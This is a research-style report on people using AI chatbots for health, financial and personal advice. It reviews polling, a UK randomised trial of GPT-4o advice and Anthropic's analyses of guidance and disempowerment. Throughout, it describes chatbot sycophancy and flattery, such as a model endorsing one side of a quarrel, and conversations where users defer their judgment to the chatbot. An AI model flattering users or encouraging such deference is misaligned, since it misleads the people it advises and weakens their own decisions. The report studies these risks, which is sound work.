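# AI chatbots as everyday advisors on health, money and moral questions: risks to society and its institutions

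## What a trusted advisor does, and what changes when the advisor is a chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language on any subject the user raises. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to write, program and look things up, and some also ask them whether to see a doctor about a lump, whether to lend a brother money, or whether a marriage is worth saving. People used to take such questions to doctors, financial advisers, clergy, friends and family.

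People confided in programs before today's chatbots existed. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that played a therapist by picking out key words in what a user typed and returning stock phrases built around them. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Weizenbaum was disturbed because users felt ELIZA understood them even though they knew how simple it was.

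### Information and personal guidance

Information is the same whoever asks for it. Examples are the side effects of statins, how a fixed-rate mortgage works, and what Kant wrote about lying. Personal guidance answers the question "what should I do?", and the answer depends on who is asking. A man whose legs ache might ask whether to stop taking his statins, a couple might ask whether to take a fixed-rate mortgage when one of them is about to change jobs, and someone might ask whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair.

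Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws a similar line. It counts a conversation as guidance when people ask what they should do in their own lives, and excludes requests for facts or general opinions. By that definition, guidance made up roughly 6% of the conversations sampled. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, since someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller may already have decided not to ring the doctor.

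Guidance is also harder to check than facts. Anyone can look up a side effect and find that the answer was wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that life choices and ethical judgments have no clear benchmark for a correct answer, which makes it difficult to tell when someone has relied too heavily on a model. People who cannot check the advice have to judge it by how much they trust the advisor.

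### What makes a human advisor trustworthy

The legal scholar Haupt, quoted in Northeastern Law's *Haupt's Scholarship Cited in Supreme Court Dissent*, places professional advice within a social relationship in which one side knows much more and the other has to trust it. The law and the professions protect that trust with guarantees, which the law professor Robbins lists in *Against an AI Privilege* while arguing that courts should not shield conversations with AI from use as evidence. A lawyer holds a licence, owes the client a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put the client's interests before the lawyer's own) and faces discipline for breaking it. A therapist has training, a code of ethics and sometimes a duty to warn others of imminent harm. Both must keep the client's secrets, which is a large part of why clients tell them the truth.

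Liability helps enforce these duties. Doctors and lawyers who depart from what their profession accepts risk sanctions and lawsuits, as Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* explains. But on 31 March 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Chiles v. Salazar* that Colorado had violated a counselor's freedom of speech by outlawing conversion therapy. The same commentary argues that the ruling greatly reduces professions' power to police the advice their members give.

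Friends and relatives offer none of this, but they know the person, often from years of contact, and the relationship continues after the advice is given. Someone who recommends a disastrous investment to a cousin still has to see that cousin afterwards. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes how people close to us hold us to account by speaking up about our drinking, objecting when we abuse a waiter, and keeping their distance if we carry on. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) adds that a friend cares about the other person's good for its own sake and has limited attention to give. Some professionals see their work this way too. In *AdvisorX* (2025), a study of a chatbot that drafts replies for university advisors, the advisors preferred to write to failing students themselves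 even when they judged the draft accurate. One said that advising sessions are sometimes the only thing that gets undergraduates to talk to them at all.

Plenty of human advice falls short of this ideal. Doctors work with insurers whose interests differ from the patient's, and friends flatter. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a decision about a charitable donation with a stranger or a chatbot. The strangers affirmed what the person was doing in 47% of conversations and challenged it outright in 3%. A chatbot that agrees too readily therefore has to be compared with people who also often agree.

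### How developers make a chatbot

Developers can build a chatbot without finding out how its advice worked out for the people who took it. They start with a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. The model can then continue a medical leaflet or a sales letter for a fake cure equally fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions. Next, people or other models judge its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. Anthropic, for instance, had Claude write two replies to each of a set of invented relationship problems, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they fitted the company's written account of how the model should behave. Finally, the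 company places standing instructions before each conversation and may add stored notes from earlier ones. The model writes each reply as a continuation of the instructions, the notes and whatever the user has typed.

A chatbot can give different advice in conversation than when asked the same question directly, so its advice doesn't necessarily reflect a settled opinion. In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants had to say how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole sum to charity all 20 times. In live conversation with participants, the same model suggested giving £36.70 on average, close to the human advisors' average of £35.90.

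### What a chatbot has, lacks and imitates

A chatbot's training text covers medicine, tax, divorce law and theology, a wider range than any single human advisor covers. But the chatbot has no licence in any of these fields, and Robbins notes that it cannot take an oath or suffer a penalty. Whether the company behind it should be liable for bad advice is a separate and contested legal question.

That company is also a party to the conversation, though users usually don't see it. Earp and colleagues call this relationship layered, because the user talks to the chatbot but deals commercially with the provider, which sets how the chatbot behaves and what it costs, and can change either. Their example is the companion app Replika, which stopped returning sexual advances after an update, and some users reported distress. A provider gains when people keep coming back, which is sometimes not good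 for them. A patient has a similar relationship with an insurer, but the patient also has a doctor, who has separate duties to the patient.

Conversations with chatbots are less confidential than many users probably assume. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out defence strategies. FBI agents seized 31 of the resulting documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026), and Judge Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that prosecutors could read his exchanges with the chatbot. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, accept the result but object to the part of the reasoning that rests on Anthropic's privacy policy. They point out that a knowledgeable friend owes no legal duty of secrecy either, and that on the same day a Michigan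 court protected the ChatGPT exchanges of someone conducting a case without a lawyer. In law, then, a chatbot is often about as confidential as a friend, but it keeps a transcript, which a friend usually does not.

A chatbot has only partial knowledge of the person it advises. It can draw on what the user has typed and any notes the software has stored, which may be more than a busy doctor gets in ten minutes, but it has no other source. A sister giving advice about a boyfriend may have met him. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, based on only one side of the quarrel.

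A chatbot can imitate a continuing relationship by replying warmly and attentively and referring back to last week's conversation, but nothing happens to it if its advice ruins someone. Earp and colleagues think designers face an awkward choice. Users may feel let down if the program often reminds them that it does not care about them, but without the reminders they may believe that it does and confide more than they otherwise would. A friend's pushback is easier to copy. Lange and colleagues propose that chatbots cool their tone, refuse some requests and actively discourage others depending on how the user behaves, but they have not tested this design framework.

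Despite these gaps, chatbots have some advantages over human advisors. They are available at any hour, and users can return to the same worry without exhausting anyone's patience. They cost little or nothing, whereas Curl and Kshirsagar report that, for legal matters in the United States, an interpreter charges $50 to $150 an hour and a forensic accountant $300 to $500. They also spare people the embarrassment of telling another person. Robbins, who opposes legal protection for these conversations, accepts that cost, stigma and shame drive people to have them. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. For them, the fair comparison is between a chatbot and no advisor at all.

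### From individual advice to social harm

Bad advice to one person is a private misfortune. The argument that chatbots could harm a society needs more than that, and it runs in four steps:

1. Large numbers of people ask chatbots for personal guidance.
2. Many of them act on the answers.
3. The answers share a bias, because they come from a few similar models.
4. The chatbot takes the place of people who would have noticed the mistake and objected.

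Ibrahim and colleagues describe two such risks but measure neither. In the short run, communities that take similar AI-generated advice may end up making similar decisions. In the long run, social norms may shift toward having an algorithm validate personal choices. Each step is an empirical claim that could be false. The harm stays small if few people ask for advice, few act on it, the errors don't push users toward the same choices, or a relative talks the user out of it.

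Wide use of chatbots for advice is the easiest step to establish. It is harder to show that people take the advice, because trusting an advisor is different from acting on what it recommends. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's recommendations. Earlier experiments found that people trusted machine advice too little in some settings and too much in others. Nobody yet knows how people adjust their trust over repeated, natural conversations, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

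In the donation experiment, greater trust in the chatbot did not lead to a detectable change in donations. Maier and colleagues analysed 572 participants, some of whom served as the human advisors. Those who talked to the chatbot rated it much more trustworthy than others rated their human advisor (d = 0.92, or 0.92 standard deviations), and it affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The uptake step did fail here, but the failure is limited because the chatbot and the human advisors recommended nearly the same sums, so following either would have led to similar donations. The study was also too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds, which would matter if millions of people were giving.

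Overlapping training text, similar methods of training on judgments and similar designs could plausibly give different companies' chatbots the same biases. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the chatbots' similarity to these causes, and cite an experiment in which models from several families, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers. A chatbot also usually returns one reply rather than the page of competing sources that a search engine returns.

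Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people face the same pension decision and each asks a different relative. If each relative independently has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, about 100 people get bad advice, give or take ten. If all 1,000 instead ask one chatbot with the same chance of being wrong on that question, the expected number is still 100, but either everyone gets bad advice or no one does. A chatbot could therefore be more accurate than the average relative and still produce larger collective mistakes. The contrast is smaller in practice, because relatives read the same newspapers and chatbots vary their answers with the wording of the question. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the case warrants, is a shared fault that doesn't push everyone toward the same decision, since two people in the same quarrel may each be told they are right. Developers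 can also reduce a chatbot's faults for many users at once, which no one can do with relatives. Anthropic reports that one Claude model was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance.

Displacement is the step with the least direct evidence so far. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned having also sought support elsewhere, from family, professionals or other digital sources. The other 78% may have done so without mentioning it, and a transcript cannot show whom they would have asked instead of the chatbot. The worry also extends beyond advice. Lange and colleagues suggest that people used to a companion that never objects may start to expect the same of their friends.

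There is some experimental evidence that machines can change how people treat one another. *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (Christakis, 2023) describes a study of 1,024 people in 64 groups who could contribute to a common good or leave that to others. More than 60% contributed at the start. A few bots that never contributed eventually brought cooperation to a halt, while cooperative bots made people more generous than usual. But the players thought the bots were human, and the bots gave no advice.

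## How many people take advice from chatbots, and about what

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and asked whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% said yes, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. The true rise may be larger, because the 2024 survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which also counts those who tried one and stopped. In the 2026 survey, 24% used one daily. ChatGPT was the most widely used, with 44% of adults using it, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude.

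Estimates for Britain vary more. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* estimates that half the population uses AI weekly. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which 58% had used a large language model and 35% did so at least weekly. It also cites a Microsoft estimate that 17.8% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI by early 2026, most of them in middle- and high-income countries.

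Only some of this use is for advice. In Pew's February survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information and 10% for emotional support or advice. Anthropic found that roughly 6% of Claude conversations sought guidance, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Pew's because it is a share of conversations rather than people. If someone has a hundred conversations a year and six of them seek advice about her marriage, 6% of her conversations seek guidance, but a survey would count her as a person who asks chatbots for advice.

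### Health

The most detailed figures are about health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report on a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. According to the question wording that Pew Research Center (2026) published alongside it, interviewers first asked everyone whether they ever use chatbots, and 51% said they did. They then asked those users, 1,919 people, whether they ever use chatbots for each of eight "health and medical reasons". Converted to shares of all adults, the answers were:

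| Reason | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28% |
| To figure out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| To get health information at little or no cost | 22% |
| To get information about treatments | 22% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% |
| To help understand lab results | 20% |
| To get information they are uncomfortable talking about | 18% |
| To help decide whether to go to a doctor | 15% |
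| At least one of these | 34% |

A third of adults, and two thirds of chatbot users, use chatbots for at least one health purpose. Nearly all of these people gave several reasons, and the reasons overlap. For example, a woman might paste in her blood test at midnight because a chatbot is quick, free and available at that hour.

Only the last of the eight reasons, given by 15% of American adults, or roughly 40 million people, is plainly a request for personal guidance. Asking what is causing a symptom often serves much the same purpose, since someone who learns that a headache is probably harmless may well decide not to see a doctor. But some of the 25% who ask about a symptom will already have booked an appointment. The 22% who ask about a doctor's diagnosis have evidently seen a doctor, so at least on those occasions they used the chatbot in addition to seeing a doctor.

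In a Pew survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% of people who use chatbots for health information called it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and only 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful. These ratings are little guide to accuracy, which users often cannot check. Pew also asked only current users, so the results exclude anyone who stopped after getting a useless answer.

### How the wording changes the answer

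Pew has asked about chatbots and health in three surveys within nine months, using the same standing panel of Americans each time. The results range from 7% to 40%. For the earliest, reported in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026), Pew surveyed 5,111 adults from 20 to 26 October 2025.

| Survey | What counts as a yes | Share of US adults |
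|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gets health information from chatbots "often" or "extremely often" | 7% |
| October 2025 | The same, at least "sometimes" | 22% |
| October 2025 | The same, at least "rarely" | 40% |
| February 2026 | Uses chatbots "to get medical advice" | 20% |
| June 2026 | Ever uses chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

The October survey's figure depends on which answers count. Pasquini and colleagues counted people who answered "sometimes" or more often and reported 22%, compared with 34% in June. Another 18% answered "rarely", and including them raises the October figure to 40%, which is higher than June's.

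The share was higher in the earlier survey, even though fewer people used chatbots then, probably because Pew asked everyone the health question in October but in June asked only those who had first said they use chatbots. Someone who has typed a symptom into ChatGPT twice could truthfully answer "rarely" in October. In June, the same person could say they don't use chatbots, and so not be asked about health.

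Growth cannot explain the gap between 20% in February and 34% in June either, because overall chatbot use rose by only two percentage points between those months. The wording of the questions is a more likely cause. "Medical advice" is a rather formal phrase, and someone who asks a chatbot what a cholesterol reading means may not think of it as advice. A list of eight specific reasons reminds people of things they have done.

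KFF, an American health policy research organisation, also got different results when it worded the question differently. In a poll from February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. In May, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults how often, if at all, they use AI tools or chatbots "to find health information and advice". Only 41% said never, so nearly six in ten used them at least sometimes. Few did so frequently: 7% said daily, another 13% at least weekly, 9% at least monthly and 31% "occasionally". Many people who chose "occasionally" would probably not have recalled a particular occasion in the past year.

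The KFF question is useful for tracking change because KFF had asked it before. In June 2024, 63% said they never used AI for health, so the share who use it at all rose by more than 20 points in two years. Most of the new users ask only occasionally, since weekly use rose from 13% to 20% and daily use only from 6% to 7%.

Somewhere between a third and three fifths of American adults have used a chatbot for health in some way. About a fifth do so regularly, which means weekly in KFF's figure and at least "sometimes" in Pew's. The two figures match partly by coincidence, since "sometimes" could mean twice a year.

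### Money

The best American evidence on financial advice is a poll for which Gallup, with the financial services firm Edward Jones, surveyed 5,075 adults aged 21 and over from 20 March to 6 April 2026. About one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, according to Morga's (2026) Associated Press report, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*. The headline is wrong because the figure leaves out everyone who sought no advice. Most Americans had sought some, so the share of all adults is below 20%, but probably not far below.

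AI came well behind several older sources. Among those who had sought advice, 73% relied on their own internet research, 35% asked a relative and about a third went to a professional adviser. Friends were about level with AI, at roughly two in ten. Age made a large difference:

| Generation | Turned to AI | Turned to a professional adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | about 25% | 14% |
| Millennials | about 25% | 21% |
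| Gen X | 16% | 34% |
| Baby boomers | 7% | 55% |

Young adults who look for money advice are more likely to ask a chatbot than a professional. Chatbots have not necessarily replaced advisers, though. Morga points out that cost often keeps younger adults from hiring an adviser, and many of them would not have had one anyway. A single poll also cannot show whether today's 25-year-olds will go to advisers, as their parents did, once they have a pension to worry about, or keep asking chatbots.

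The figure for internet research probably includes some additional AI use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Someone who searches for "should I pay off my mortgage early" and reads only the summary has taken guidance from a language model, but is likely to tell Gallup that he did his own research online.

It is harder to tell how many people in the UK ask chatbots about money, because pollsters group money with other subjects. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports a national poll from September 2026 in which 35% of UK adults had asked an AI tool for information or advice about a practical problem, whether with housing, benefits, the law or money. A further 35% had not done so but were open to it. The first figure combines people who looked up a fact, such as a tenant checking her notice period,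 with people who sought advice, such as a tenant asking whether to stop paying rent, and some of them may not have asked about money at all. AdviceUK's members provide free advice through human advisers, so it has a stake in the poll's other results, such as the finding that 81% agreed AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems.

### Relationships and other personal problems

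Estimates of how many people in Britain use AI for personal advice differ by a factor of more than two. In Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, 18% had used AI as a source of advice on personal problems. In a survey of 2,000 British adults by the polling firm Opinium for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, 21% used chatbots for personal guidance, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. The foundation published that figure on 22 October 2026. Two and a half months earlier, the price comparison service Uswitch had reported that 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for advice on "something personal", according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026).

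Growth in use cannot explain the gap between Uswitch's 43% and the Social Market Foundation's 21%, because the higher figure came first. Uswitch counted more subjects as personal, and the ones people named most often were health, money and career. The Social Market Foundation's figure covers personal and relationship matters. Uswitch also counted everyone who had ever asked a chatbot about such subjects, whereas the think tank's wording refers to people who use chatbots this way. The 43% would badly overstate the share of Britons who ask chatbots about their marriages, and even the 21% includes people with other kinds of personal question.

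In December 2025, Enock and Margetts, at the Oxford Internet Institute, surveyed 2,002 UK adults. They asked everyone who had used a chatbot more than once or twice how often they do so "for personal and emotional support". Their examples, talking through relationship problems and asking for help with important decisions, are close to personal guidance. They report the answers of regular users, who use chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 12% answered "very often" and 19% "occasionally", a total of 31%. Another 24% answered "very rarely". By comparison, 91% used chatbots at least occasionally for practical tasks such as writing text or looking up facts.

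The 31% applies only to weekly users, who made up about 68% of the sample, so about 21% of everyone surveyed used a chatbot for personal support at least occasionally. This is coincidentally the same as the Social Market Foundation's figure. But Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and they warn that its members are likely to be more comfortable online than the public. In their sample, 59% had a degree and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in the BBC study. If the BBC's figure of 35% for weekly use is closer to the true rate, the same calculation gives about 11% of UK adults. This is a cautious estimate because it leaves out anyone who uses a chatbot less than once a week, perhaps only when something has gone wrong at home.

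American figures for this kind of advice are lower than the British ones. Pew's February survey found 10% for "emotional support or advice", and at about the same time KFF found 16% for mental health information and advice over the past year. The gap between the two countries may be largely due to how the questions were worded, since someone who asked a chatbot how to phrase a difficult message to his brother would not naturally say yes to either American question.

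In a Social Market Foundation poll, 54% of British adults who had used chatbots for personal advice said it was more helpful than advice from friends and family, and another 30% found the two equally helpful. About 420 people answered this question, so sampling error alone could put the 54% off by about five points in either direction. They had chosen to use chatbots this way, some perhaps because their friends and family give poor advice or are part of the problem, so the other 79% of British adults might well answer differently if they tried it. People can also find advice helpful because it comforts them, even if it isn't sound.

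### Who asks

Younger adults use chatbots for advice more than older adults do in every one of these subjects. In Pew Research Center's breakdown of the June survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for at least one health reason, against 17% of those aged 65 and over. The Social Market Foundation found that 42% of Gen Z adults consult AI on personal or relationship matters, twice the overall rate. Among the regular users in Enock and Margetts's study, the odds of seeking personal support were about a quarter lower with each additional ten years of age. Older people have more illness and usually more money to manage, so the heaviest users of chatbot advice currently have less at stake, on average, in health and money questions.

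In the Pew survey, adults with higher incomes and more education were more likely to use chatbots for health. Among upper-income adults, 48% did so, compared with 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income adults. The share was 44% among college graduates and 23% among people with a high school education or less. If chatbots were mainly helping people who have no other advisor, we would expect poorer people to use them more. Kikuchi and colleagues note that chatbot use in general follows a similar pattern, which suggests that the difference largely reflects who has taken up the technology.

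Access does seem to draw some people to chatbots, though it isn't what most distinguishes users from non-users. Pasquini and colleagues found that Americans without health insurance were more likely than insured people to get health information from chatbots, and 22% of all adults in the June survey gave low cost as a reason. In Britain, Enock and Margetts found that graduates were more likely than non-graduates to use chatbots for practical tasks but no more likely to use them for personal support.

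Other differences are large but harder to interpret. Pew found that 56% of Asian Americans used chatbots for health, compared with 39% of Hispanic adults, 35% of Black adults and 29% of white adults, though the Asian American figure covers only English speakers. In the Oxford survey, men's odds of seeking personal support were about a third lower than other respondents', but men were more likely to use chatbots for role-play. Among Americans more excited than concerned about AI, 60% used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those more concerned than excited. People may try chatbots because they are excited about AI, or become excited after good experiences with them.

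### Whether chatbots are anyone's main advisor

People who use a chatbot regularly may still rely more on another advisor. None of these polls included a question about which advisor people depend on most, so we have to judge that from rankings of several sources.

Chatbots came last among the seven sources of health information that Pasquini and colleagues asked Americans about in October 2025. The share who got health information from chatbots at least sometimes was 22%, compared with 85% for doctors and other health professionals, 66% for people with a similar condition, 60% for websites such as WebMD and 36% for social media. Most people (73%) used three or more sources at least sometimes. According to KFF figures reported by PBS, the American public broadcaster, about eight in ten adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and about three in ten had sought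 it from AI. Even uninsured people turned to chatbots much less than to professionals.

For financial advice, American adults as a whole use internet research far more than any other source. Gen Z and millennials who seek advice ask AI more often than they ask professional advisers, but few of them use professional advisers.

A chatbot may already be some people's main advisor on personal problems. If 54% of the 21% in the Social Market Foundation poll find chatbots more helpful than friends and family, that is about 11% of British adults. Some of them may now go to a chatbot first, but others may still ask friends or family much more often. The wider population still trusts people much more than chatbots. Of the respondents Enock and Margetts asked about personal relationships, 90% trusted friends and family at least somewhat, and 38% trusted chatbots. For health, the figures were 97% for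 experts and 67% for chatbots. Enock and Margetts add that people may in practice choose a source they trust well enough and can reach easily over one they trust more.

How often people use chatbots is a poor measure of how much they rely on them for advice. A healthy man may have one medical worry in two years, ask ChatGPT about it and do as it suggests. KFF would count him as an occasional user, even though the chatbot was his only advisor. A woman with diabetes may ask a chatbot about food every day but leave every decision about her insulin to her clinic. To find people like the man, a pollster would have to ask respondents about the last real decision they faced, whom they consulted and whose advice they took.

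All of these polls cover only adults in the United States or Britain, so they leave out children, teenagers and people in countries such as India, Nigeria or Brazil. Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI worldwide, but not how many ask it about an illness or a debt. Enock and Margetts note that few population-level estimates exist of how common personal and emotional use is relative to practical use. This lack of data matters most for places where doctors and financial advisors are scarce, because a chatbot is most likely to be someone's only advisor there.

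## Why people follow the advice, and when they hand over the decision

Polls show how many people ask chatbots for advice, but not how many act on it. A man who asks ChatGPT whether to leave his job can ignore the answer.

Chatbots argue for their advice more fully than people tend to. In the conversations from Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, the chatbots shared more facts than the human advisors and more often stated an opinion and gave reasons for it. Participants also judged the chatbots more rational and more convincing, but their donations barely differed, so a convincing manner isn't enough on its own. Poor reasoning does seem to put people off. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. However, a chatbot can also write a fluent justification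 for a wrong answer.

A chatbot may also seem more objective than the people the user knows, even though its advice is based only on the user's account. A sister who warns against a boyfriend might just dislike him, whereas a chatbot has no history with anyone involved.

A chatbot also leaves the user less to do than a friend who says "you should talk to him", because it will write the message. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in which Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages, including emojis, and added instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours".

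Privacy and low cost explain why people ask chatbots for advice better than they explain why people follow it. Both could still make people more likely to follow the advice by leaving them without a second opinion. Someone who has told only the chatbot about his drinking has nobody to contradict it, and a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer cannot ask one to check the chatbot's answer.

### The AI Security Institute's trial

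The best evidence on whether people act on personal guidance comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults recruited through Prolific in July 2025. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or felt undervalued at work.

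The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. In eight versions the model discussed the participant's problem. These versions covered every combination of three settings:

- **Safety:** the model had either detailed instructions to follow best practice or minimal ones.
- **Actionability:** the researchers told it to give specific, practical steps or allowed any kind of advice.
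- **Personalisation:** it either received the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers or did not.

In the ninth version, used for comparison, participants talked to the model about a hobby or interest. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants completed a follow-up survey.

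Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions from the model. Personalisation raised uptake from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two settings had no detectable effect. In Google DeepMind's five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues found that people initially reported lower uptake from models instructed to personalise, but uptake rose slightly with each session in every group (d = 0.08).

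Luettgau and colleagues also looked at whether people were more careful when more was at stake. They had a language model score the main advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of participants followed advice with high or very high stakes, and people were not detectably less likely to follow advice as the stakes rose. They were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems, but 62% said they had followed it for the most severe ones.

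Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people rely on a chatbot to the same degree whatever the possible consequences. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the percentages, because most participants raised fairly low-stakes problems and the researchers did not assign the stakes at random. "Following" advice on a large decision can also mean taking only a small step. A woman advised to change career could truthfully say she had followed the advice after updating her CV.

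Religious believers, younger participants and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, while education and gender made no detectable difference. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them. A model's overall sycophancy score did not predict whether people followed its advice, but an exploratory analysis linked flattery in particular to higher uptake.

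Very little of the advice appeared dangerous. A separate model, trained on ratings by doctors, counsellors and other professionals, screened every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. When the researchers later reviewed the flagged replies, they judged 0.09% of all GPT-4o's replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one. The detailed safety instructions made no detectable difference to this rate.

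The true rate could be higher, because the researchers reviewed only the replies that the filter flagged and would have missed any other harmful ones. The professionals also often disagreed about how harmful a reply was. Because the participants were not patients with serious illnesses, the trial provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o answers difficult medical questions accurately.

The advice did not improve people's well-being more than talking about hobbies did. The researchers measured well-being with a single score that combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, health and social life. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, but by the follow-up the groups did not detectably differ. Roughly 6–8% of participants in each condition developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold or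 became clearly worse, and the rates were similar in the hobby group.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. People who were already motivated to change something may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better. The trial also had no group that skipped the conversation, so it cannot show whether the advice was better than nothing. People also seek advice for reasons other than well-being. Someone who learns how to negotiate a pay rise may benefit a great deal without scoring higher on a mood questionnaire three weeks later.

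### Reported uptake and uptake of human advice

The 75.6% figure is based on participants' own reports, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember or give the answer they think the researchers want. In the hobby group, six in ten said yes after a casual chat, which suggests how readily people do so. A yes might also refer to one suggestion out of ten, or to something the person would have done anyway, such as going to bed earlier. The trial cannot show how much behaviour the chatbot changed, because it had no comparison group that went without advice.

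Researchers who study human advice usually measure uptake differently. A participant makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final answer. The "weight of advice" is the share of the distance towards the advisor that the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled data on 17,296 people, measured how far people move from their first estimate toward an advisor's. When the advisor's description gave no hint of how good they were, people moved 37% of the way on average. At that rate, someone who first guesses that a town has 10,000 inhabitants and then hears 20,000 from an advisor would settle on 13,700. The average was 32% when the description suggested a poor advisor and 48% when it suggested a good one.

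People seem to move about as far towards advice from AI as towards advice from humans. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants moved 41% of the way towards a personal AI's recommendation and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment on choosing a pension portfolio, with no human advisor for comparison. Most participants moved in the direction the AI recommended but still gave considerable weight to their own first choice. Two general-purpose models with identical information gave materially different advice, and a substantial part of the difference carried over into people's decisions. People who use different chatbots are therefore somewhat less likely to make the same errors, but this does not apply to people who use the same one.

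The trial's 75.6% uptake rate doesn't show that people follow chatbots more readily than they follow other people. Luettgau and colleagues call the rate surprising because earlier research found that people take human advice selectively. But their rate is the share of people who followed the advice at all, while the 37% from the earlier research is how far the average person moved towards the advice. If everyone moved a third of the way, they could all truthfully say they had followed it.

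### Conversations in which people give up their own judgment

A person can take advice and still make the decision, but a person who defers accepts the advisor's verdict in place of their own judgment. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often this might happen. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They had one Claude model screen out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rate the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives the approximate rates:

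| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

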